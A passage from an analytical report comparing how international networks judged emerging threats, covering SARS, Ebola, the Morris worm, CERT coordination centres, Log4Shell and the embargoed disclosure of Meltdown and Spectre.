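South Africa had all six parts in place when Omicron appeared, so that case can't show what happens without them. Two earlier epidemics come closer to showing it. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, spread from southern China in the winter of 2002–03, when no international group had the job of investigating unknown respiratory diseases. Ebola spread through West Africa for months in 2014 before WHO declared an emergency. Neither is a clean test, because WHO already had some useful arrangements both times, and the conclusions depend heavily on whether those count as a network.

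### Guangdong before the alarm

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, a city in Guangdong Province, on 16 November 2002, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). On 2 January 2003, two patients in Heyuan, another Guangdong city, had atypical pneumonia (pneumonia without the usual bacterial cause) and had infected several hospital staff. The province's disease control centre investigated and found clusters in six other cities, going back to November. On 3 February the province made it compulsory to report such cases, using a standard definition.

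WHO received its first official report, of 305 cases and five deaths, on 11 February, 87 days after the Foshan case and 40 days after Heyuan. It also had an unofficial source, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian computer program that searched more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for signs of disease. The program had picked up some of the earliest hints of the outbreak in November. But it could only find rumours, and WHO couldn't examine a patient or a sample in Guangdong without China's consent. International law at the time did not oblige China to report the disease.

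The official information was also reassuring. WHO's notice of 14 February, *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), relayed the Chinese authorities' view that the outbreak was coming under control. In late March those authorities raised their count through 28 February to 792 cases and 31 deaths. On 2 April a WHO team got permission to visit the province.

A review written ten years later, *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, attributes the three-month delay to a lack of field investigators, reference laboratories and openness in southern China. A lack of investigators fits poorly with events in Heyuan, where provincial investigators did find the pattern. Huang argues in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) that the structure of China's central government accounts for most of its early resistance to working with outsiders. This explanation seems more accurate.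 Guangdong had some ability to detect the outbreak, but its findings stayed inside China because there was no shared data and no agreed access.

On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, already ill, and infected at least 12 other guests and visitors. They started outbreaks in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto, where hospital staff treated patients without protection because they didn't know a new disease existed. WHO concluded in May 2003 that the failure to report the early cases had made further international spread "almost inevitable". The epidemic infected more than 8,000 people and killed about a tenth of them, according to LeDuc and Barry (2004) in *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century*.

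### Hanoi, and a judgement without a cause

On 28 February Carlo Urbani, an epidemiologist in WHO's Hanoi office, examined a patient with severe, unexplained pneumonia and alerted WHO's regional office. (He died of SARS a month later.) By 11 March at least 20 hospital workers in Hanoi and 23 in Hong Kong were ill. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and a stronger one on 15 March, which named the disease and advised travellers and airlines.

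WHO issued its second alert partly because nobody knew the cause of the disease. It also cited the danger to health workers and patients' families, the failure of every drug doctors had tried, the number of previously healthy people who had deteriorated quickly, and the apparent spread to North America and Europe. WHO still had not ruled out influenza and had some hope that the disease would die out by itself. It therefore judged how seriously to take SARS a month before anyone knew the cause.

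The first signal of SARS came no later than the Heyuan cluster, the first shared report was the one of 11 February, and the first agreed judgement was the alert of 12 March, at least 69 days after the signal. Counting from Hanoi instead gives 12 days to the first alert, within the fourteen-day cutoff, and 15 to the second, just outside it. The Hanoi count measures how quickly WHO could act once one of its own staff had seen a patient, but it leaves out the period in which the epidemic escaped.

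The alerts probably helped. WHO reported that afterwards every country with imported cases, except for provinces in China, prevented further spread or kept it very low. But WHO was assessing its own work, and it acknowledged that preparations made after the 2001 anthrax letters might also explain the results in countries such as the United States.

### Eleven laboratories and a weekend of telephone calls

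On 15 March WHO also decided to set up a network of laboratories to find the cause. It telephoned candidates that weekend, and all of them agreed to join. *A multicentre collaboration to investigate the cause of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (Stöhr, 2003) gives a day-by-day account. Stöhr coordinated the network for WHO, so his praise for it needs some discounting, but he also records the wrong turns.

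WHO (2003) counted 11 initial member laboratories in nine countries, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China. Laboratories in Beijing and Guangdong joined in early April, bringing the total to 13 in ten countries. The laboratories held a telephone conference every day and posted their results on a secure WHO website, including microscope pictures, test protocols, family trees of viruses, and the sequences of primers, the short pieces of genetic material that a PCR test needs to find its target. They also sent one another samples, so several laboratories could examine material from the same patient with different methods.

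The members were academic competitors, so WHO wrote rules to make it safe for them to share data. They could use one another's data only for the joint project, and nobody could release a result without approval from the laboratory that produced it. GISAID's terms later served much the same purpose for virus sequences.

The first lead on the cause of SARS was wrong. On 18 March German scientists reported what looked like a paramyxovirus, a member of the family that includes measles, in a patient in Frankfurt. The same day the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported signs of human metapneumovirus, a virus in the same family. The Rotterdam laboratory that had discovered metapneumovirus sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to fetch samples, and by 21 March it had shown that the samples contained no metapneumovirus.

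Later on the 21st, scientists at Hong Kong University told the others by email that they had grown an unknown virus from two patients. Patients' blood contained rising levels of antibodies to it, while blood donated long before the outbreak contained none. On 22 March the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta saw coronavirus-like particles under the microscope. On the 23rd, eight days after the first telephone calls, the CDC confirmed from a genetic sequence that the virus was a coronavirus.

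Proving that this virus caused the disease took longer, because laboratories kept finding other possible causes. Canadian scientists found metapneumovirus in patients, and the Beijing laboratory kept reporting chlamydia, a bacterium, in samples from people who had died. The Rotterdam group therefore infected monkeys with the coronavirus, with metapneumovirus, or with both. The coronavirus alone caused the full disease, while metapneumovirus alone caused only a runny nose and did not make monkeys infected with the coronavirus any sicker.

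The laboratories' representatives met in Geneva, and on 16 April WHO announced the cause, 32 days after the first calls and 30 days after the network began work on 17 March. Stöhr told reporters that his colleagues had reached a "consensus agreement", according to Dawn's *WHO confirms coronavirus as cause of SARS*. However, KFF Health News' *WHO Announces Coronavirus as Cause of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* quotes a CDC spokesperson as saying that US officials would verify the Dutch findings before accepting them as final.

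The collaboration may not have found the virus much sooner than a single laboratory would have. LeDuc and Barry report that laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and Atlanta isolated it almost simultaneously, which suggests that any one of them could have managed alone, although the discoveries weren't quite independent because the laboratories had been exchanging information for days. The clearer benefit was in ruling out wrong answers. One laboratory that found metapneumovirus in its own patients might have announced it as the cause, and another might have announced chlamydia. With all the results on one website, the laboratories could see that only the coronavirus turned up consistently.

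### How much was improvised

WHO modelled the collaboration partly on its influenza network, which in 2003 linked 112 national influenza centres in 83 countries with four WHO collaborating centres. These laboratories had been more watchful since the reports from Guangdong in early February. They activated their pandemic plans on 19 February, after Hong Kong confirmed bird flu in a boy who had travelled to another Chinese province. When samples arrived from Hanoi, Singapore and Hong Kong, the network's laboratories tested them for every influenza strain and other known causes of pneumonia and found none, so the new collaboration started with many possible causes already ruled out.

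Some of the same institutions then joined the SARS work. WHO listed the Rotterdam and Paris laboratories in the network as national influenza centres. The selection criteria are better evidence of earlier ties. WHO wanted laboratories with outstanding experience in detecting many kinds of microbe, access to SARS samples, the ability to prove causation, and "a history of collaboration in international investigations" that WHO had coordinated. If WHO applied that last criterion strictly, it had worked with every member before.

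The other existing structure was the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which WHO launched in April 2000. Its partners are institutions that lend experts to countries that ask for help in an outbreak. It had 60 partners at its founding, according to *Make science evolve into a One Health approach*, and more than 320 by 2024, according to *Strengthening regional preparedness and surge workforce* (Salmon, 2024). The launch formalised work that had already begun. Between January 1998 and March 2002, WHO and its partners investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries.

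GOARN teams in Vietnam and Hong Kong were collecting information on patients while the laboratories were still ruling out influenza. *Learning from SARS* also reports that WHO set up the laboratory collaboration through GOARN, and that GOARN recruited more than 60 medical teams for the affected areas.

Two of the six parts were in place before the first signal of SARS: WHO had experienced people it could call and enough authority to convene them. Sensing was only partly in place. In March 2003 WHO created a shared website for data, terms for exchanging samples and a case definition within days, because the people involved already knew its methods and, in many cases, one another. It had no scale for ranking the threat, so it issued an alert and then a stronger one.

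SARS is consistent with the strong claim if GOARN and the influenza centres count as a network "for that kind of threat". On a stricter reading, no network for unknown pneumonias existed, yet WHO still reached a sound judgement 12 days after Urbani's report. Both readings are fair. The case makes it hard to believe that a network must be specialised to be useful, since people who had prepared for influenza were very good at identifying a different virus.

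### Ebola: a known virus and a late verdict

Unlike the SARS virus, Ebola had been known since 1976, and laboratories already had tests for it. The probable first patient of the West African epidemic, a small boy in a village in south-eastern Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. Local health staff investigated a cluster of deaths there in late January 2014 and suspected cholera. In mid-March, after hospitals in the area had reported an unexplained and often fatal fever, samples went to a laboratory in Lyon, which identified Ebola around 21 March. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

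On 8 August, about 20 weeks after the laboratory result, WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations. By May 2015 the epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, mainly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

The three dates are hard to assign here. The first signal was the January cluster, and the first shared report came in March, when word reached people outside Guinea's health service. WHO could name the threat on 23 March but didn't decide how seriously to take it until August. In April it called the outbreak "unprecedented" at a press conference, which might count as a judgement of seriousness, but no international mobilisation followed. If the August declaration is taken as the first agreed judgement, it came more than six months after the first signal.

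WHO's Executive Board asked for an independent review in January 2015. The director-general appointed six outsiders under Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam. Their final report (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015) describes gaps in most of the six parts.

- Sensing was poor. Surveillance in the affected countries was weak, families hid cases, and there were hardly any rapid tests in the early months.
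- Shared data was missing. Organisations used conflicting definitions of a case, and some were unwilling to pool their figures.
- Access to samples was adequate, as the quick result from Lyon shows. Access to communities was another matter, especially in Guinea, where people distrusted the authorities after years of upheaval.
- Practised people existed, but in small numbers. WHO's regional office for Africa had fewer than ten people for outbreaks and emergencies across the whole region, after budget cuts between 2011 and 2013.
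- Authority existed on paper. The director-general could declare an emergency on the advice of a committee of experts, and did so only in August.
- The common scale had a single step, because the regulations allowed WHO to declare an international emergency or nothing.

Guinea's weaknesses were not unusual. By November 2014 only 64 countries had told WHO, based on their own assessments, that they had the surveillance and response capacities the regulations required. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not replied.

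### Why the declaration waited until August

After 21 March, WHO's leaders knew what the disease was, how it killed and how it passed between people. But they were slow to grasp how this outbreak differed from earlier ones, which had been small and contained. This one had reached cities, people were moving widely across the region, and unsafe burials continued. In the terms of WHO's risk assessment manual, they knew the hazard but misjudged exposure and context.

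Better data might have corrected WHO's senior leaders, so the delay wasn't purely due to a lack of courage. But experienced WHO staff, some just back from the field, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had sent messages about how serious the crisis was. The panel concluded that either these messages never reached senior leaders or the leaders didn't recognise their significance. Its interim report of May 2015 had said it was "still unclear" why warnings from about May to July 2014 hadn't led to an adequate response.

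The final report lists reasons without ranking them. WHO worried about confronting governments, some of which at first denied the extent of the outbreak, and about damaging their economies. It had been criticised for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009. Negotiations with the countries were difficult, and the panel thought senior staff hoped good diplomacy would be enough. These reasons all concern the willingness to issue a judgement, and a faster test would not have removed them.

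The economic worry was justified. More than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO advised, and southern Africa later faced similar restrictions over Omicron. The panel suggested insurance that would pay out to countries hit by a health crisis, and asked for a study of sanctions against governments that impose unjustified restrictions.

It also proposed an intermediate level of alert, which WHO agreed to put before a review committee. Officials who were reluctant to declare a full emergency in April might have agreed to this lower level. WHO could class BA.2.86 as a variant under monitoring on the basis of four sequences because doing so required little of anyone. But a middle level could also let cautious officials put off declaring a full emergency, and they might have kept Ebola there in June, when the evidence already justified more.

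WHO had weaker formal powers in 2003 than in 2014 and knew far less about SARS than about Ebola, yet it issued a worldwide alert within two weeks of Urbani's report. It may have acted faster partly because SARS was killing people in hospitals in Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, while Ebola was spreading in poor countries with few flights. Leaders and budgets also differed, so comparing the two cases can't show which difference mattered most.

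### What can be assembled in days

The response to SARS showed that people who already know one another can build the technical side of a network very quickly. Telephone calls over a weekend led to joint work on Monday. Programmers did something similar in 1988, when they improvised a defence against the Morris worm, an early self-spreading computer program.

Authority seems much harder to improvise. The panel estimated that setting up a new international agency takes one to two years, because governments must first agree on its role, governance and budget. The special Ebola mission that the United Nations created in September 2014 attracted political support and money, but the panel found it less successful at coordinating work in the affected countries. The panel thought the mission might have been unnecessary if the UN had used its existing arrangements earlier.

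Good collaboration could not make up for the time lost before it started. If the SARS laboratories had identified the virus on their first day of work, they would have saved 30 days, but 87 days had passed between the first known case and the first official report to WHO. The laboratories could not have begun much sooner, because they depended on patients who had fallen ill outside mainland China. Laboratories from Guangdong, where the epidemic began, joined them only in April, when the virus had been in the province for more than four months.

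## CERT coordination centres, from the Morris worm to Log4Shell

The programmers who improvised a defence against the Morris worm in November 1988 had no agency to call and no agreed way to reach one another. Within six weeks the US government had founded a team to fill that gap, and other organisations soon set up their own. Software therefore allows a rough comparison of responses before and after such teams existed, which wasn't possible in the virus cases.

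### Two nights of telephone calls

In 1988 the internet linked more than 500 networks and over 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites. Nobody managed the internet as a whole, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. On the evening of 2 November, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself from machine to machine. It got in through a debugging feature that a developer had left switched on in a mail program, and through a programming error in "finger", a service for looking up other users. It also guessed weak passwords and exploited the trust between machines on the same local network. It destroyed no files, but its copies piled up until infected computers became almost unusable.

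Stanford University and the RAND Corporation noticed the worm at about 9 pm Eastern time. Later that night Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center sent a mailing list the first warning, which named several sites under attack and gave a telephone number at the University of California, Berkeley. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) gives the time of this message as 11:28 pm, while *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an account by analysts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives 2:28 am. The two times differ by exactly three hours, the gap between Eastern and Pacific time, so one of them is probably a time zone error. Berkeley, which distributed its own version of the Unix operating system, posted a repair for the mail program at about 6 am on Thursday.

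The hole in the finger service took longer to close, although several people found it independently. Ed Wang of Berkeley worked it out at about 8 am and emailed a colleague, who didn't read the message until the crisis was over. At about 6 pm Ron Hoffmann of MIT saw an attack from a machine that everyone had thought immune. His group telephoned Berkeley, where people already suspected the finger service. Bill Sommerfeld, who worked with the MIT group, then guessed the exact error and proved it with a harmless program that exploited it to send back the word "Bozo!".

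At 3:34 am, Andy Sudduth of Harvard sent an anonymous warning that told administrators to fix the finger service or turn it off. MIT's analysts could have had this information early that morning, but they first saw the message on Saturday, when their work was largely done. Both accounts say it took 26 hours to reach MIT, but its time stamps show about 50.

On Thursday evening two MIT students decoded the text hidden inside a captured copy of the worm. After midnight a larger group divided up the program and began to reconstruct its source code, the readable version that programmers write. A group at Berkeley was doing the same with help from Unix experts who happened to be in town for a workshop. The MIT group finished at about 5 am Eastern on Friday and the Berkeley group at about 9 am. By that evening most sites had removed the worm.

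### What got in the way

Defensive measures caused much of the delay. Many sites disconnected from the network, which stopped the worm but also cut them off from news of the repairs. MIT's Media Lab shut off its mail and posted a notice that it would stay off until someone worked out a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Defence officials closed the mail links between the military network and the research network from late Thursday morning until Friday.

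GAO found that users didn't know how to report the worm or whom to tell. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice on repairs and had no Unix expert to evaluate it. People also struggled to prove their identity. When MIT's analysts called Berkeley at 5:45 am on Friday to exchange code, they had trouble convincing the person who answered that they weren't the attackers.

Nobody was responsible for counting how many computers the worm infected. The widely quoted figure of 6,000 came from a guess at MIT that a tenth of its 2,000 machines were infected. Journalists then applied that proportion to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated between 1,000 and 3,000. Within two days, analysts had described precisely how the worm worked, but the number of infected computers remained uncertain by a factor of three or more.

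The first signal of the worm came on the evening of 2 November, and Yee's message that night was the first shared report. The closest thing to a first agreed judgement came on 8 November, when more than 75 researchers and officials met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, to compare their findings. That was six days after the first signal, well within the fourteen-day cutoff. An earlier candidate is MIT's press conference at noon on Friday 4 November, where its staff could explain with confidence what the worm did.

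Of the six parts, only access was fully in place. Every victim had a copy of the worm, and Berkeley gave its users the source code of its system. Mailing lists served as shared data for as long as the lists kept working. Skilled people existed, but nobody had a list of them. Sensing was poor, since the military network's monitoring centre mistook the worm's traffic for routine activity. No organisation had the authority to judge, and there was no common scale.

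The Morris worm is a counterexample to the strong claim unless personal acquaintance counts as a network, and counting it would leave the claim nearly empty. The participants credited an "old boy network" for the analysis. However, the worm was unusually easy to study, and several of the people studying it maintained the software it attacked. Neither would be true of a flaw in a company's secret code.

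### The first CERT

The meeting's participants asked for a coordination centre, a response team, and an emergency channel that would still work if the network went down. The same day, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded much of the early internet, also proposed a standing team. DARPA had helped to check repairs and pass them on during the attack, according to a recollection quoted in Communications of the ACM. Scherlis and Squires wanted elite programmers from industry, government and universities to take one-year turns on call, overseen by senior officials who could authorise quick action. They warned that any formal arrangement had to be at least as efficient as the informal one that had just worked.

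DARPA chose a more modest plan. According to Claims Journal (2015), its deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, and they agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. The article gives 6 December as the date of the public announcement, though one copy of DARPA's press release (1988) is dated 13 December. DARPA called the team the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, a name now used for any team that receives reports of computer emergencies and coordinates the response among organisations. The original became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

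DARPA argued that there were too many kinds of computer and network for any single organisation to have all the expertise in house, so the centre would build a list of contacts and coordinate them. DeHart (1989), writing for the centre, similarly described its mission as supplementing the ways in which "informally organized experts" already dealt with emergencies. In effect, DARPA gave experts who already knew one another a telephone line that was staffed at all hours.

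It is hard to show that this made assessment faster. In June 1989, GAO still thought the internet needed a focal point with powers over policy, which CERT/CC lacked. Two sister teams followed, one for the military's unclassified network and one for the Department of Energy, but the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) noted that none of the three had yet faced an emergency on the worm's scale.

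The clearer gain was in dealing with software suppliers. More than a month after the worm, several had reportedly still not provided repairs for the holes it had used, and none had attended the November meeting. One large supplier told GAO that a single repair could require about 12 versions, each of which needed testing. In November and December 1988, intruders broke into the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the Mitre Corporation through a flaw that Berkeley had repaired in October. Livermore was still waiting for another supplier's version of the repair. By 1991 CERT/CC had taken on the job of telling suppliers about weaknesses, though nobody had planned this as its main work.

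### How a coordination centre handles a report

The procedure has changed in its details since then, but a typical case runs as follows.

1. Someone reports a flaw, often after failing to get an answer from the company concerned. CERT/CC handles cases on a web platform called VINCE, where the reporter and the affected companies can talk to one another.
2. Analysts confirm the flaw. A good report includes a proof of concept, a small program or set of instructions that triggers the problem, so the analysts can repeat it.
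3. They look for every supplier whose products contain the flaw. This can be the slowest step, because products borrow code from one another and the borrowing is poorly documented.
4. An authorised body assigns an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Large companies and software foundations can number flaws in their own products.
5. Analysts give the flaw a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
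6. The centre publishes an advisory, ideally on the day the suppliers release their repairs. Until then, the participants usually keep the flaw secret under an embargo.

The identifier looks like a clerical detail, but it solves the problem Los Alamos had in 1988, since two notices with the same number concern the same flaw. The score supplies a common scale. Under the version in use in 2021, analysts rate how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows, then combine the two. Log4Shell, the flaw discussed below, was reachable over a network, simple to use, and needed neither a password nor any action by the victim. Its ease of exploitation therefore came to

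$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.9$$

and its damage to about 6.0, the maximum. The formula adds these and multiplies by 1.08 if the flaw lets an attacker reach beyond the faulty component, which gives about 10.7. The scale stops at 10, so Log4Shell scored 10.0.

CVSS has an advantage over WHO's variant classes in the first days, because analysts can score a flaw by reading the code, before any attack. For the same reason, the score measures only the hazard. It doesn't reflect whether an organisation runs the faulty program or whether attackers are interested in the flaw.

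### FIRST and the colours of information

Teams in different countries and sectors need a way to find and trust one another. In 1990 several of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), partly because a worm that hit a NASA network in October 1989 had exposed poor communication between the new teams. A 1994 FIRST press pack gives the secretariat's address at NIST, the US standards institute, and lists teams from the US Air Force and the British government alongside CERT/CC. FIRST now has several hundred member teams worldwide, which meet, train together and vouch for new members. It also maintains CVSS.

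It also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, under which whoever supplies information labels it to show how far it may be shared. Red restricts it to the individual recipients. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, or only within the organisation if the supplier adds the word "strict". Green allows sharing within the wider security community but not with the public, and clear sets no limit.

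The protocol has no legal force, and a careless recipient can ignore it. It still saves time, because a company can send an early finding to fifty teams without negotiating an agreement with each. In 1988 the lack of such rules caused a quarrel. When someone at Purdue University made a partly decoded copy of the worm available, the National Computer Security Center arranged calls to university officials, including the president, until the file was taken down. MIT's analysts thought the file was harmless, since any infected site could produce the same thing, and complained that the centre had pushed people around.

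### Log4Shell: sixteen days, then one

Log4j is a free program that other programs use to record their activity. Thousands of software packages contain it, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data while writing a record. An attacker who could get specially worded text into the record, for instance by typing it into a search box, could make Log4j fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it. This flaw, now known as Log4Shell, stayed in place for eight years.

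The fullest account of Log4Shell is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud emailed a description of the flaw and a proof of concept to the Apache Software Foundation's published security address. The foundation thought Log4j was too widely used for an embargo to be practical. Its volunteers worked on the repair in public, as open-source projects usually do, and posted a trial version on 6 December without a warning about the flaw.

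On 9 December the engineer wrote again that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. A security company called BoundaryX had posted a partly obscured picture of an attack. The board thought BoundaryX or someone connected with it might have found the flaw by studying the trial version, but couldn't confirm this. The foundation rushed out the official fix on 10 December. That day the CVE entry became public, NIST analysts scored the flaw at 10.0, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told users to upgrade.

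The date of Alibaba's discovery isn't public, so 24 November has to serve as both the first signal and the first shared report. The first agreed judgement came 16 days later, on 10 December, just past the cutoff and slower than for the Morris worm. But the count for the Morris worm began with an attack already under way, while this one began with a private email. Counted from public disclosure, the judgement took one day. The board found hardly any sign of exploitation before disclosure, though one company had seen activity on 1 and 2 December that looked like someone testing the engineer's proof of concept.

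Before that email, five of the six parts were in place: the CVE catalogue, open source code, practised teams, CISA's authority and the scoring system. The sixth, sensing, depended on one engineer happening to look.

### What the existing ties contributed

CISA had announced the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 to plan and share information with large technology and security companies. (The board dates it to December in one note.) During the emergency, CISA received 17 analyses through the group days before the companies published them. It also received material that never became public but that it could use to improve its guidance. The agency opened channels on the messaging service Slack for companies and government departments to exchange findings as they came in, and worked with the VINCE team on remedies for makers of industrial control systems.

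Older contacts also helped in the response to Log4Shell. On 13 December CISA opened a public list of affected products, and the Dutch national cyber centre and an independent researcher, Kevin Beaumont, made important contributions to it. On 22 December agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued a joint advisory with CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used a system for ranking vulnerabilities that it had introduced after serious flaws in Microsoft's email software earlier that year.

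The board's praise needs some discounting because its chair, Robert Silvers, was a senior official of the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, and CISA staff supported its work. The network also did not raise the first alarm for most people. Many of those interviewed had heard about Log4Shell on Twitter, where unverified accounts sometimes published useful information before the official sources did. The collaborative probably saved days in analysing particular attacks, which matters when attackers start within hours, but any competent reader of the code could see that the flaw was severe.

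Openness also brought too much information. Defenders had to read notices from Apache, suppliers, agencies and journalists, and the advice kept changing as researchers found further flaws. Apache issued three more upgrades to fix these by the end of December. Defenders struggled to tell which instructions were current, whereas in 1988 people had struggled to find one reliable repair. Researchers scanning the internet for vulnerable machines also looked much like attackers.

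### No customer list

It was clear on the first day that Log4Shell was severe, but not which systems it affected. The volunteers behind Log4j didn't know who used it, which is normal for free software. Companies often didn't know either, because Log4j was buried inside products they had bought from others. Suppliers had begun to provide software bills of materials, which list a product's components, but none of the groups using them told the US Cyber Safety Review Board that the lists had helped them find Log4j. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own systems.

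As with Ebola, experts understood the hazard far better than the exposure. This time they erred in the opposite direction, and exploitation turned out lower than many had predicted. By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It was cautious about this finding because there was no central record of such attacks and most victims didn't have to report them.

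The board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone with enough security experience could have caught the flaw, but the volunteers had no access to such a reviewer. Open-source projects also generally lack the dedicated teams that large companies have for handling vulnerability reports. Coordinators can contact such a project quickly, but the person who must write the fix may have another job.

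Alibaba may have been penalised after reporting the flaw, as South Africa was by the flight bans that followed its report of Omicron. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache, and news organisations reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company. The board couldn't confirm the reason. It worried that such penalties would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to those who can fix them, and that early reports would let the Chinese government exploit flaws before others had fixed them.

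### The bodies since 2022

The US government had created the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, bringing together officials and company experts to study major incidents much as air accident investigators do, according to the summary in *CSRB Review*. That October, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) reported that it could not compel evidence and that some organisations had refused to cooperate. Its members had filled staffing gaps in their own time, and the review had taken 136 days instead of the planned 90. The board asked Congress for a law establishing it, limited subpoena powers and a steady budget.

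Congress passed no such law, so the board continued to depend on the executive branch. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The dismissal stopped the board's investigation into how Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies.

The US government pays MITRE, a non-profit organisation, to run the CVE catalogue. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would lapse the next day, and CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. Members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation to take it over, and in May the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened a separate database. Having more than one catalogue protects against a lapse in American funding, but it could also bring back the old confusion if the catalogues gave different numbers to the same flaw.

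CISA lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. The catalogue and the scoring system can survive that, because hundreds of organisations use them every day. The agency's contacts with companies are more fragile, because they depend on particular people on both sides knowing each other. It is hard to judge how much the cuts have slowed the agency, partly because the board dismissed in January 2025 would have examined the next incident like Log4Shell.

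## Vendor security teams: Meltdown and Spectre

Unlike the volunteers behind Log4j, who published their code and didn't know who used it, a large hardware or software company usually keeps its code and designs private and knows its direct customers by name. Its vendor security team, which receives and assesses reports of flaws in its products, therefore often knows more about a flaw than any public body does. The team also has a large say in who else finds out.

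Usually, someone outside the company first reports a problem to a published address. The team's engineers reproduce it and search the source code or chip designs for its cause. An outsider typically sees only a symptom, but the engineers can tell which other products share the faulty part and whether a slightly different attack would get around the obvious fix. The team then has a fix written and tested, and publishes an advisory.

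Even the vendor rarely knows everything about a flaw. Arm, a British company, designs processors that other firms manufacture. Joyce Kim told the US Senate on Arm's behalf that some customers build its finished designs, while others design their own compatible chips (Kim 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*). Arm can't say how a flaw affects the second group's chips because it never sees their designs. Intel sells components and relies on computer makers to get repairs to users.

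### Coordinated disclosure and its time limits

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. Without a time limit, a company could leave the flaw unfixed for years while attackers found it too. If the limit is too short, attackers learn of the flaw from the public announcement before users have a fix. The usual limits are a compromise. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in any company's products, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

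Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the same Senate committee that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was "largely a solved problem", but disclosure among many vendors was not (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). He recommended following the supply chain by telling the makers of the faulty part first, then the companies that build on it, and in rare cases the operators of vital services. He also thought the embargo should be shorter when more parties are told, because each additional recipient might leak.

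### How the attacks work

Meltdown and Spectre exploit speculative execution, a technique that makes processors faster. Instead of sitting idle, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but it leaves a trace that an attacker can use. The trace is in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read faster than main memory.

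1. The attacker gets the processor to read a secret byte speculatively.
2. Further speculative instructions use the value of that byte, which can be anything from 0 to 255, to choose which of 256 memory locations to load.
3. The attacker times a read from each location. The fast one is in the cache, and its position gives the value of the byte.

Meltdown lets an ordinary program read the operating system's protected memory, because the affected chips enforce the permission check too late. Spectre tricks another program into leaking its own data. Repeating either attack reveals passwords or encryption keys one byte at a time. Cloud companies were particularly exposed, because unrelated customers run programs on the same machine.

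The repair required chipmakers to change microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and operating system makers to change how their software used the processor. The embargo therefore had to include competitors and their customers from the start. Manion said that only new hardware would fully remove most of the vulnerabilities.

### Seven months of secrecy

Project Zero told Arm about the flaws on 1 June 2017 and Intel the same month. Arm verified them within days, and within ten days had informed the customers who design their own chips. Project Zero's standard 90-day embargo would have ended on 30 August. After consulting the companies, it extended the embargo to 9 January 2018, a total of 222 days.

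Other researchers had found the same flaws independently. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) listed discoverers from Project Zero, the companies Cyberus and Rambus, and several universities, including Graz, Maryland and Adelaide. The flaws had existed for more than two decades, and Manion noted that researchers had discussed the underlying problem in 1995. When several teams reach the same result within a short time, an intelligence agency could have reached it too, which makes a long embargo riskier than it looks. No one has shown that an agency had found these flaws.

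The chipmakers told Amazon, Microsoft and Apple about the flaws. Once the mitigations were far enough along, Intel told certain computer manufacturers and cloud providers, which had to keep the information confidential until 9 January. The volunteers who maintain FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. Arm waited until January to tell the customers who build its finished designs, reasoning that they wouldn't need to create their own mitigations.

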